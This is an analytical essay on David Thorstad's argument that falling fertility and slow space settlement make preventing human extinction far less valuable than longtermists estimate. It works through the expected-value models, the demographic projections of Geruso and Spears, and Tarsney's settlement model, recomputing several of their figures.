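# David Thorstad's population objection to the value of preventing human extinction

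## How future lives are counted, and what Thorstad objects to

David Thorstad's population objection concerns how much good it does to prevent human extinction. Philosophers who think it does enormous good usually estimate the number of future lives by multiplying the number of people the Earth or the galaxy could support by the time humanity might last there. Thorstad replies that human populations do not simply grow to the size their surroundings allow, so the number of lives at stake may be many orders of magnitude smaller.

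Thorstad argues against longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, mainly because so many people may live in it. Many longtermists want to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and some have made very large estimates of the benefit. Thorstad discusses two of these estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that lowering existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated in 2021 that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life from malaria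 with bed nets at about $5,000.

### The paper and its versions

David Thorstad's CV lists a Harvard doctorate in 2020, three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (which also issued Greaves and MacAskill's paper) and a post at Vanderbilt University from August 2023. He began publishing the argument in May 2023 on his blog, Reflective Altruism, with the post *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*. The institute issued the full version that July as a working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and the journal *Ethics* published it in 2024, dropping "Three" from the title.

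The working paper's introduction says that, on many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk will be "far from astronomical". Thorstad has said that the draft he submitted also included this sentence, and that a referee found it too weak. In the article he claims instead that on many assumptions short-term projects are better than longtermist ones, even within models that leading effective altruists proposed. (Effective altruism is the movement, close to longtermism, that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) He also told a podcast interviewer, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, that he "had to rewrite some of the demographics section" after people pressed him about uncertainty. That section contains the population objection, so numbers in the working paper may differ from those in the article.

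### The expected-value argument

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose N people will live in the future if humanity survives and none if it does not. Then an act that lowers the probability of extinction by f adds f × N lives in expectation.

In Bostrom's example, humanity never leaves the Earth and keeps a population of one billion for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is the hundred million in his claim. Bostrom regarded the scenario as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

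Philosophers who dislike the conclusion have mostly attacked its moral premises. Some deny that creating happy people makes the world better, and others object to staking so much on tiny probabilities or give less weight to people in the distant future. Thorstad thinks that many of these objections are hard to sustain when saving a life is taken to cost only fourteen cents, and that they would be stronger if someone first reduced N to a defensible size. He therefore grants his opponents nearly all of their ethical premises. He assumes totalism, the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so that additional good lives add value. He also takes a broadly consequentialist approach, judging acts that affect existential risk by their outcomes.

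Thorstad also models only extinction, leaving out other existential catastrophes, such as humanity surviving under a permanent tyranny. Many of the estimates he examines have the same restriction, and he does not want opponents to accuse him of fiddling with the model. He adds that on many views little value would remain after such a catastrophe anyway, and that including it would complicate the mathematics. Readers who are unconvinced can apply his conclusions to extinction alone.

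Because Thorstad grants so much, the word "mistakes" in his title has caused some irritation. Toby Ord, who wrote the longtermist book *The Precipice* (2020), commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that the title alludes to Derek Parfit's "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", which corrected errors in ordinary moral reasoning. Ord pointed out that Thorstad accepts the moral reasoning and disputes assumptions about how risk and population will develop. That is a fair description of the paper, though empirical errors can make an estimate badly wrong as easily as ethical errors can.

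### Capacity multiplied by duration

Longtermists have usually estimated the number N by multiplying a region's carrying capacity by the number of centuries for which humanity might occupy it. Carrying capacity is the number of people the region could support, which Thorstad expresses in lives per century. If each person lives a hundred years, a steady population of ten billion amounts to 10¹⁰ lives per century. Thorstad collects five estimates of this kind in the working paper.

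| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |

MacAskill illustrates his own estimate in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by asking the reader to picture every ten billion people as one stick figure. The people who have lived so far make up about ten stick figures. If humanity stays on Earth at a population of ten billion for another five hundred million years, future people will make up five million more, enough to fill twenty thousand pages at 250 per page.

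The five totals differ by a factor of 10²², and most of that difference comes from whether humanity leaves the Earth. All five use a single population figure for every century and a single duration, and assume that humanity is certain to survive that long. Thorstad's first two "mistakes" concern the duration, and the third, which is the population objection, concerns the population figure.

### What extinction risk does to the duration

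Humanity faces a risk of extinction in every century it reaches. If that risk is r per century, the cumulative risk, or the probability of extinction at some point during n centuries, is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Even a modest r makes long survival unlikely. At 1% per century, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand.

Thorstad's first complaint is that Bostrom's risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ only looks small, and in the first blog post he called Bostrom's estimate "worse than false: it is badly misleading". The reduction is in cumulative risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average under two in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million; the formula gives about 1.8.) Ord puts existential risk in the present century at about one in six, and participants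 in a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19%. From those levels, the risk would have to fall about a hundred-thousandfold and stay that low. People alive now can perhaps reduce the risk in their own century and the next few, but they can do very little about the risk in the millionth.

The second complaint concerns background risk, the extinction risk per century that remains whatever a given intervention achieves. A programme that prevents a deadly pandemic leaves humanity exposed to nuclear war and everything else, so its benefit lasts only until one of the other dangers strikes. Thorstad builds this in by weighting each century's lives by the probability that humanity reaches the end of that century. With a capacity of K lives per century and a constant risk r, the first century contributes K(1 − r), the second K(1 − r)², and so on. Over a long period the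 series adds up to approximately

K(1 − r) / r.

With a steady population of ten billion (K = 10¹⁰) and r = 0.2, which is close to what many longtermists believe about the present century, the expected number of future lives is 10¹⁰ × 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 × 10¹⁰, four centuries' worth of people. At r = 0.01, it is 10¹⁰ × 0.99 / 0.01, or roughly 10¹². The formula no longer includes duration, so MacAskill's five million centuries and Greaves and MacAskill's ten thousand centuries give the same answer.

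The formula also gives the value of reducing risk. An act that lowers the risk in the present century alone by f adds f × K / r expected lives. Thorstad uses this result, measured in years of life, to evaluate spending on biosecurity. In Bostrom's scenario, with one billion people and f = 10⁻⁸, the gain is fifty lives at r = 0.2 and a thousand at r = 0.01, compared with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million.

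All of this assumes that r stays at its current level, which Ord disputes. Some lineages achieve extremely low risk. The nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid, has been around for some 500 million years. Ord observed that if humanity had one chance in 400 of lasting as long, that chance alone would give it an expected future of more than a million years. He thinks that Bostrom's reasoning needs only a slight possibility, perhaps one in a million, that risk will someday fall so far, and that the intervention itself need not cause the fall. The expected value would then still be large, but smaller than Bostrom's figure. At one in a million, the 10¹⁶ lives of the conservative scenario shrink to 10¹⁰ in expectation, of which a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk saves a hundred. Ord's best guess of the probability is much higher than one in a million, so the disagreement is mainly about whether risk will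 soon drop and stay low. Longtermists call this prediction the time of perils hypothesis. Thorstad argues against it in a separate paper and mostly leaves it aside in this one.

### Feasible populations and likely populations

Background risk shortens the future but does not change K. At r = 0.01, the expected population of the Milky Way falls from 10³⁶ lives to about 10²⁷, which is still far more than enough to outweigh any benefit to people alive today. Even this lower figure is generous, because Thorstad spreads the galactic population evenly over time. Settlers would start from one planet and reach their greatest numbers late, in centuries that humanity is less likely to see. The total remains astronomical because of the assumption that people will fill the space available to them.

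The third mistake, as Thorstad describes it, is to confuse two questions. The technical question is how many lives a region could support if humanity filled it to capacity. The demographic question is how many lives it is likely to support, given how human populations change through births, deaths and migration. The value of preventing extinction depends on the demographic question, because only people who will actually live gain anything from humanity's survival. The estimates in the table answer only the technical question, because they measure how large a population is feasible.

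K in the formula should be replaced by P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, the numbers of lives that people would actually live in each century if humanity survived. Expected future lives are then the sum of P₁(1 − r), P₂(1 − r)² and the later terms. Capacity limits each P but gives no reason to expect a population near that limit. If the numbers shrink from one century to the next, the sum can stay small even with no risk of extinction by catastrophe (r = 0). The demographic projection Thorstad relies on gives about thirty billion future births with no extinction risk, fewer than the forty billion lives that a permanently full Earth would give at a risk of 20% per century.

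The third mistake therefore affects some longtermists whom the second does not. A longtermist who expects the time of perils to end soon can set r close to zero and recover the long durations in the table, but a low r does not increase the number of people alive in each century. For those who accept both corrections, the reductions multiply. If background risk cuts the expected number of lives by a factor of 1,000 and a smaller population cuts it by a further factor of 100, the value of survival falls by a factor of 100,000.

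Greaves and MacAskill also estimated how many digital minds each region could hold, meaning possible conscious beings that run on computers and whose welfare would count morally. Thorstad sets these aside when he states the third mistake. He thinks it is still an open question whether such lives are possible, how likely anyone is to create them and what value they would have. He also notes that digital populations might grow quite differently from human ones.

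## Falling birth rates and the projection of thirty billion future people

For most of history, the number of people alive was close to the number that could be supported. People wanted more children than they could feed, so food and land limited the population. When the economy grew, the population rose until average income fell back to near subsistence. Economists call this pattern Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. In a Malthusian world, it makes some sense to estimate the future population from carrying capacity, because the population keeps growing until it reaches that limit.

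Industrialisation broke the pattern. Thorstad points out that current technology could support far more than eight billion people at well above subsistence, yet people have not had enough children to reach that number. He lists several influences that lower fertility, including women's empowerment and paid work, changing ideas about family, and the decline of religion. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, the economists whose projection he relies on, are less confident about the causes. In *With a Whimper*, a book chapter they first circulated in 2023, they write that "nobody really knows" why fertility is falling nearly everywhere. In south India, for instance, it is below replacement although only a minority of women have paid jobs. Thorstad's argument doesn't require a settled explanation, because it depends only on the observation that birth rates no longer rise when there is room for more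 people.

### Fertility below replacement

The usual measure of birth rates is the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current rates. The replacement level, at which each generation is as large as the last, is slightly above two because women bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls and a few children die before they can become parents. Geruso and Spears put it at about 2.05, while many demographers use 2.1.

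Thorstad takes his figures from UN publications of 2022. The world's total fertility rate was then about 2.3, down from more than five in 1965. He gives national rates of 1.1 for South Korea, 1.3 for Italy, 1.4 for Japan, 1.7 for China and Brazil, and 1.8 for the United States. The Chinese figure may be too high, since Geruso and Spears, also using UN statistics, give 1.25. Thorstad reports that demographers were fairly confident that the population would stop growing by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then decline.

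In its next revision, the UN (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN had expected a decade earlier. The UN still listed this revision as its latest in September 2026. The director of the UN's population division put the probability of a peak this century at about 80%, according to the bne IntelliNews article *World population set to peak decades sooner than previously projected*.

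Birth rates may be falling even faster than that. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think that the world's fertility rate is probably below replacement as of 2026. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the fall has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. They expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades before the UN's date, as Aris (2026) reported in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Africa raises the world average the most. Its fertility rate is still 4.1, according to PRB's *Beyond the Headlines*, but fertility in sub-Saharan Africa has also been falling for decades.

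### How a shrinking population adds up

A decline from 10.3 to 10.2 billion would barely affect the longtermists' estimates. Thorstad's case depends on what happens after 2100 if fertility stays low, and a simple sum shows why. Let B be the number of births in the next generation, and suppose that each generation after it is R times as large as the one before. The total number of future births is then

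B + BR + BR² + … = B / (1 − R).

The world has about 140 million births a year, or 4.2 billion in a generation of thirty years. If fertility everywhere were 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020, and replacement were 2.05, then R, the ratio of each generation's size to that of the one before, would be 1.66/2.05, or about 0.81. Total births would be 4.2 billion divided by 0.19 (1 − R), or about 22 billion. Births never quite reach zero in this formula, but 85% of them would happen before 2300.

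The sum is finite only while R stays below 1. The exact fertility rate makes only a moderate difference to the total when it is well below replacement, but a very large one near replacement. A rate of 1.2 children per woman gives about 10 billion future births, 2.0 gives 172 billion, and 2.04 gives about 860 billion. At 2.05, every generation adds another 4.2 billion for as long as humanity lasts. Over a million years that is 1.4 × 10¹⁴ births, slightly more than the 10¹⁴ lives that Greaves and MacAskill allow for the Earth. Thorstad's low total therefore requires fertility to stay below replacement, on average, permanently.

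### Geruso and Spears's projection

Geruso and Spears do the calculation with a cohort-component model, which demographers use to track each year's births as people age, have children and die. They follow the UN's medium projection to 2100 and then let every country converge, over the following few decades, to one fixed fertility rate. They run the model for five rates, each already found in some country or region.

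| Long-run fertility rate | Where it holds now | Share of all human births already past | Future births, in groups of ten billion | Year births fall below 10 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 3 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 3 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2 | 2270 |

This is where Thorstad gets his figure of thirty billion future people, which reduces MacAskill's five million stick figures to two or three. Thirty billion is rounded down. If 77% of all births are past, and there have been about 120 billion so far, the top row implies about 35 billion still to come.

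At a rate of 1.66, the projection gives a total of just under 30 billion, compared with 22 billion from the simple sum, because fertility declines only gradually on the UN's path. The projection also makes the total look less sensitive to the long-run rate. The simple sum rises about fourfold, from 8 billion births at a rate of 1.0 to 34 billion at 1.8, while the projection's highest total is less than twice its lowest. The projection varies less because all five scenarios share the same births up to 2100, which make up a large part of the total at the lowest rates.

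Geruso and Spears chose 1.66 children per woman as an illustration, not a forecast, but it is close to several forecasts. For 2100, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis projected 1.67 and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected 1.66, while the UN's central figure was 1.86. Their chapter was published in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad edited with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett. Geruso's summary of the chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism*, still gives fewer than thirty billion future lives. In their book *After the Spike*, published the same year, Geruso and Spears used the newer American average of 1.6, as an extract in Literary Hub shows.

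They expect low fertility to last mainly because of the record of completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have by the end of their childbearing years. The total fertility rate dips when women postpone births and recovers when the postponed births arrive, but completed fertility changes only if women end up having more or fewer children. Among women born since 1950, it has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with trustworthy statistics and has not risen above 2 again in any of them. A newer article by Geruso and Spears (2026), *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, concludes that persistent low fertility is "a likely future". It counts 24 countries that fell below 1.9, none of which has returned to 2.1, according to quotations in Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026).

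Coercion has not worked either. When Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, its total fertility rate rose briefly, but the policy had no effect on completed fertility.

The record of zero out of 27 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Women born in 1950 finished having children in the 1990s, and women born after about 1980 may not have finished yet, so the record covers roughly one generation. The countries also went through many of the same social changes at the same time, so they amount to considerably fewer than 27 independent trials. The record is a good reason to expect low fertility in 2100, but a much weaker basis for predicting fertility in the year 3000.

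### What Geruso and Spears do not predict

Geruso and Spears would probably agree about the year 3000. They say there is "something silly about following the projection down forever", and they see little chance that the mathematics would hold until the last couple has only one child. They use the projection to show how quickly humanity could become small enough to be vulnerable. At a fertility rate of 1.66, the world would have 20 million births a year by about 2345, as it last did in the ninth century.

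Geruso and Spears draw a different practical conclusion from Thorstad's and regard depopulation as a danger that longtermists should try to avert, partly because a smaller population would have fewer scientists and a smaller economy. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether it threatens ten million people or ten billion, but ten billion can pay for it much more easily. In *After the Spike*, they argue for stabilising the population, though they think this is unlikely unless societies choose it and work for it. They note that at least one longtermist, MacAskill, mentions the risk of depopulation when he discusses economic stagnation in *What We Owe the Future*.

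They cite 2023 projections by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, which extend to 2300 and give a chance of about 90% that world fertility will stay below replacement until then, with a median rate of 1.72 at the end. The projections strongly support a shrinking population over the next few centuries, but they don't cover the million years after that, and the size of the total depends on those years. If fertility stayed at 1.66 until 2300 and then returned to replacement, each later generation would have about 630 million births. Over a million years, those would add up to about 2 × 10¹³, roughly a thousand times the simple sum's 22 billion. Even a small chance of such a recovery can therefore dominate the expected value.

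### Could fertility recover?

The best-known argument for a recovery in birth rates appeals to groups that have many children, such as the Amish. If their descendants also have many children, they will make up a growing share of the population and eventually raise the average above replacement. In 2019, Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied the same reasoning to genes, arguing that people who inherit a disposition to have more children will leave more descendants, so selection should eventually raise fertility again.

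Geruso and Spears reply that the group's own fertility would have to stay high and its children would have to keep to its way of life. On the first condition, they cite work on India by Sam Arenberg and colleagues, which they updated with a later survey. It divides women into sixteen groups by education, region and religion, and fertility is falling in all of them. On the second condition, keeping half of the children would not be enough even for a group that averages four per woman. Such a group would almost double in a generation if all of them stayed, but with half adopting the habits of everyone else, it would fall just short of replacing itself (4/2.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.98). Studies of families find that fertility passes from parents to children, but only weakly. Tom Vogl estimated in 2020 that, in populations with fertility below three, differences between high- and low-fertility families raise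 the overall rate by 4% on average, which would lift 1.66 to about 1.73.

Selection would also take a long time. In simulations by Warren (2015), a small group with consistently very high fertility needed about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population, and its effect was probably still modest in 2300. Thorstad adds that this is plenty of time for the group's norms to change.

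These replies work well against anyone who expects a recovery in the next two or three centuries, but they do less to show that a recovery will never happen. By a simple calculation, a fertility rate of 1.66 would still leave about a million births a year after seven centuries, so selection could still operate. Arenberg and colleagues argue that neither the evidence nor the models of heritability give reason to think that growth is bound to continue. That is a good answer to someone who is sure of growth, but Thorstad's total of thirty billion depends on confidence that growth will not return. A genetic disposition to have more children would also be harder to leave behind than a religion.

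Technology might also make children cheaper or less work to raise. Thorstad mentions the automation of housework and childcare, and treatments that enhance fertility. He is sceptical because fertility kept falling even as washing machines and disposable nappies made raising children much easier, incomes grew, and working hours fell by nearly half in many countries. In the forum thread *How do longtermists respond to With a Whimper*, one commenter imagines a free artificial womb that produces a baby at the push of a button, and thinks that most childless people they know would not push it.

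The washing machine is a fair precedent for devices that save parents time, but a less useful one for technologies that would change who raises children, or whether a child needs parents in the usual sense. Geruso and Spears allow that artificial wombs and "synthetic nannies" might someday take over the work of bearing and raising children. They doubt that anyone can be confident this will happen in the next 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has shrunk too far.

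Other critics think low fertility is too recent to extrapolate. *Are We Running Out of People?* (2025), a review of *After the Spike* in Advisor Perspectives, compares Spears and Geruso with the Club of Rome, whose 1970s forecasts pointed to mass starvation. The reviewer argues that those forecasts failed because they assumed people would not respond to changing circumstances by having fewer children, and that the new forecasts make the opposite mistake.

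Geruso and Spears reply that although very low fertility is recent, fertility has been declining for a long time. In France it has been falling since the 1700s, and in many countries it fell below two children per woman without leveling off. Japan has been below replacement for fifty years with no sign of a force that pulls fertility back up. They also doubt that people have the right incentives to react. Nobody can choose the average family size, even though a couple can choose to have two children, and no single family or country gains enough from a larger world population to make producing it worthwhile. I think the Club of Rome comparison still partly holds, because forecasters in 1970 could not name the mechanism that would prove them wrong either.

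Falling birth rates can reverse, as they did in the post-war baby boom, the only large rise in fertility that Geruso and Spears find in the modern record.

Thorstad also argues, without relying on a prediction about fertility, that even if birth rates recover, the population need not expand quickly to carrying capacity and stay there. This matters a great deal for estimates in which people fill the solar system or the galaxy, but much less for estimates confined to the Earth, where the recovery after 2300 described above would give about a fifth of Greaves and MacAskill's 10¹⁴ lives.

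### Catastrophes short of extinction

Whether a shrunken population grows back also affects the choice between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between the first and no catastrophe at all, because extinction also prevents all later generations. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), later a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Alexandrie and Eden question the assumption that survivors would restore the population. They divide the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost at once, which gives a ratio of 1 for extinction. If governments already divide their spending to get the most short-run benefit, extra money does the most long-run good where this ratio is highest.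 In a Malthusian model, survivors have more resources each and raise more children until the population recovers, so the ratio for a smaller disaster is below 1. If social norms fix family size, a population that loses half its members stays half as large as it would have been, and the ratio is 1. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages, so time spent on children costs more in lost earnings. With their parameters, the ratio rises above 1 for shocks that kill more than about 13% of people and is highest at about 35%. Spending to prevent a disaster of that size could then do more long-run good than spending to prevent extinction. Alexandrie and Eden caution against drawing any stronger conclusion from their calibration, and they allow that Malthusian conditions could return if selection raises fertility as Collins and Page expect.

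## The objection tested on a model of space settlement

The projection of thirty billion future people fails if Malthusian conditions return, so Thorstad runs a second test that assumes they do. He grants that people will fill every planet they reach, and that technology will let them settle the galaxy at great speed. He argues that populations need time to grow, and that this alone makes preventing extinction much less valuable. The philosopher Christian Tarsney built the model Thorstad uses in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), to find out whether the far future is too unpredictable for longtermism to be right.

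### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two ways to spend a million dollars. The neartermist option, N, pays for public health programmes in poor countries and yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life in full health). He gets this number from GiveWell's estimate of about $3,000 per life saved by vitamin A supplements, counting thirty years for each life. The longtermist option, L, pays for something like research on pandemic risks, and very slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Its expected value is

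EV(L) = p ∫ [vₑ + vₛ n(s(t − tₗ))] e^(−rt) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = t_f.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Increase in the probability of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| t | Years after that first millennium | runs from 0 to t_f |
| vₑ | Life-years per year on Earth | 6 billion |
| vₛ | Life-years per year around each settled star | 300 million |
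| n(x) | Number of stars within x light-years of Earth | (4/3)πx³ × 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ inside the Milky Way |
| s | Speed at which settlement spreads | 0.1 of light speed |
| tₗ | Time at which settlement begins | 0 |
| t_f | Time after which the universe cannot support life | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | Annual risk of an event that cancels the effect of L | left open |

The bracketed term is the value of having a civilisation at time t, and e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has cancelled the effect of L by then. Extinction would cancel it, and so would the arrival of a replacement civilisation, since the galaxy would then be inhabited whether or not humanity had survived. Thorstad sets replacements aside and treats r as the annual risk of extinction, whereas the background-risk formula uses the risk per century.

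Tarsney chose most of these values to be unfavourable to longtermism. For p, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that time. This would take 10¹⁶ working hours, of which a million dollars buys about 20,000, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The figure of 300 million people per star allows for the many stars without a planet like Earth.

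With these values, L beats N if r is below 0.000135, or about 1.34% per century. Tarsney thinks this is at the high end of plausible long-run values. At that level of risk, L does 99% of its good within about 74,000 years, so the 10¹⁴-year limit hardly matters.

### Thorstad's change

In Tarsney's model, settlement spreads onward as soon as settlers reach a star. Thorstad thinks demographers would expect slower expansion, because the first settlers on a planet find plenty of resources and have little reason to leave. People set out for another world only after population and economic growth have made the planet crowded and opportunities scarce. He supposes that this takes a thousand years and that the next star is five light-years away, so settlement spreads at 0.005 of light speed, a twentieth of Tarsney's figure. With nothing else changed, he reports that r must be below 0.0000145, or 0.145%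 per century, for L to have the higher expected value.

The size of the drop follows from the shape of the model. After t years, settlers occupy a sphere of radius st, which contains a number of stars proportional to (st)³. The integral of t³e^(−rt) over all future time is 6/r⁴. If d is the density of stars, the expected value of the settled stars is therefore approximately

8π p vₛ d s³ / r⁴.

At the break-even risk, this equals 10,000 life-years. If s changes and the other values stay fixed, s³/r⁴ must stay constant, so the break-even risk is proportional to s^(3/4). Dividing s by 20 therefore divides the break-even risk by 20^(3/4), or about 9.5.

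The fourth power also explains why delay alone lowers the value so much. At r = 0.000135, the expected wait before extinction is about 7,400 years. In that time, a frontier moving at a tenth of light speed travels 740 light-years and reaches about 37,000 stars at Tarsney's density. Thorstad's frontier travels 37 light-years and reaches fewer than five.

Thorstad's working paper contains two slips, neither of which weakens his argument. A footnote swaps the densities of stars inside and outside the Milky Way, giving 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ per cubic light-year inside and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ outside. (Tarsney has 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ inside and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ outside.) The printed densities would put the break-even risk for slow settlement near 0.0000015, a tenth of what Thorstad reports, so he presumably used the right ones in his calculation. Tarsney's values give 0.0000143, within 2% of Thorstad's result.

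The other slip makes his result look weaker than it is. Thorstad writes that at the old break-even risk of 0.000135, N is now "five hundred times" as valuable as L. The correct figure is about 4,700 times, because the value of the settled stars falls by a factor of 20³, or 8,000, while slow settlement does not affect the people on Earth. A misplaced decimal point would account for most of the difference.

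Changing the speed reverses the ranking of L and N only for values of r between about 0.000014 and 0.000135. This is a narrow band, since Tarsney thinks r could be anywhere from just under 10⁻² to 10⁻²⁰ or less. Someone who expects the risk to stay near Ord's one in six per century should prefer N in both versions, and someone who expects one in a million per year should prefer L in both.

### Does the frontier have to wait?

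It is not unreasonable to assume that settlers could fill a planet in a thousand years, but Thorstad is right to call the assumption optimistic. For 10,000 settlers to become 300 million in that time, their numbers must grow by about 1% a year. With generations of thirty years, that takes roughly 2.8 children per woman, far more than rich countries have now.

It is much less clear that nobody would leave until the planet was full. Thorstad's source for the pattern is a general book on contemporary migration, which is weak evidence for a claim about interstellar settlers. Crowding may well explain when most people leave, but the speed of the frontier depends on when the first people leave, and one ship from each colony is enough to keep it moving. People might go for religious or political reasons, or out of curiosity. If colonies sent out their first ships after a hundred years, and those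 ships took fifty years to cover five light-years, settlement would spread at 0.033 times the speed of light. The break-even risk would then be about 0.00006, a little under half of Tarsney's.

Suppose instead that planets take a thousand years to fill but settlers move on to new stars without waiting. Tarsney acknowledges that his model leaves out such a "ramp-up period". Adding it, by counting nothing from a star until a thousand years after settlers arrive, lowers the break-even risk only from 0.000135 to 0.000131. So almost all of Thorstad's reduction comes from assuming that settlers wait before moving on, rather than from the time populations take to grow.

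The assumed distance of five light-years also counts against longtermists, although Thorstad presents it as generous to them because habitable planets are rarer than stars. When the wait is fixed at a thousand years, shorter journeys make the frontier move more slowly. The distance also conflicts with how the model counts the stars that settlers reach. That count follows Tarsney in averaging the Milky Way's stars over a huge sphere of mostly empty space, which puts them about 36 light-years apart.

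One fix is to keep Tarsney's density and have settlers travel 36 light-years, which takes 360 years at a tenth of light speed. The frontier then moves at 0.026 of light speed, and the break-even risk is 0.00005. The other is to keep the distance of five light-years and use a density at which stars are really that close together, which gives a break-even risk of 0.000062. Nearly all the value then arises within about 800 light-years of Earth, where a local density is more suitable than a galactic average. With this second fix, the slowdown still reduces the value by up to a factor of 9.5, but from a higher starting point.

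| Assumption | Speed (fraction of light speed) | Break-even risk per year | Per century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarsney's model | 0.1 | 0.000135 | 1.34% |
| Planets fill slowly, frontier does not wait | 0.1 | 0.000131 | 1.3% |
| Frontier waits, stars 5 light-years apart throughout | 0.005 | 0.000062 | 0.6% |
| Frontier waits, stars 36 light-years apart throughout | 0.026 | 0.00005 | 0.5% |
| Thorstad's variant, recomputed | 0.005 | 0.0000143 | 0.14% |
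| Humanity never leaves the solar system | 0 | 0.000000012 | 0.0001% |

The last row comes from Tarsney's second model, in which humanity stays on Earth and the population never grows. This model makes L far harder to justify than Thorstad's variant does. The case for L therefore depends much more on whether people settle other stars at all than on how long they pause on the way.

Machines might also go ahead of the settlers. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes earlier work in which a civilisation uses a small fraction of a solar system's resources to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. The probes then repeat the process to reach the stars in each galaxy. A probe needs raw materials to launch more probes, but it doesn't need an overcrowded planet. However, the probes add no human lives until people arrive. If those people come only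 from full planets, they will spread as slowly as Thorstad supposes, however far ahead the probes are. Probes would speed up human settlement only if they could carry people or raise them on arrival.

Slow settlers would still have enough time to cross the galaxy if nothing killed them first. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) models a settlement front moving through the galaxy, with either 100 or 1,000 years between launches. Even with the longer interval, the front crosses the galaxy in less time than the galaxy has existed. At Thorstad's speed, crossing 100,000 light-years would take twenty million years. That is short compared with the age of the galaxy, but about 2,700 times as long as a civilisation with r = 0.000135 would be expected to survive.

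### Constant risk on many worlds

Both versions of the model keep r the same whether humanity occupies one planet or a million. That is hard to accept for dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which threaten one world at a time. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, accepts that many and perhaps most settlements would remain vulnerable, but doubts that all of them would. Some writers fear wars between worlds, but Rendall replies that the distances would make such wars difficult and probably pointless, as distance once did for wars between Europe and the Americas.

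Tarsney anticipated much of this. He argues that the dangers settlement clearly protects against are small compared with engineered pathogens, nuclear war and artificial superintelligence, against which it may offer little defence. Hardly anyone a century ago imagined today's most worrying risks, so future technology may create others. His model also begins a thousand years from now, when any especially dangerous period may already be over. He keeps r constant partly to make his assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

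That last reason suits Tarsney's purpose better than Thorstad's. An assumption unfavourable to longtermism strengthens the case for it if longtermism survives, but if longtermism fails, the fault may lie in the assumption. Suppose that r is 0.000135 for the thousand years before the first new colony matures, and 0.00001 from then on. Humanity has an 87% chance of surviving the first period, and L is then worth more than three times as much as N, even at Thorstad's speed. A longtermist needs a reason to expect r to fall that much. Distance alone is a reason only for disasters that cannot travel between stars, and a hostile machine intelligence could perhaps follow the settlers.

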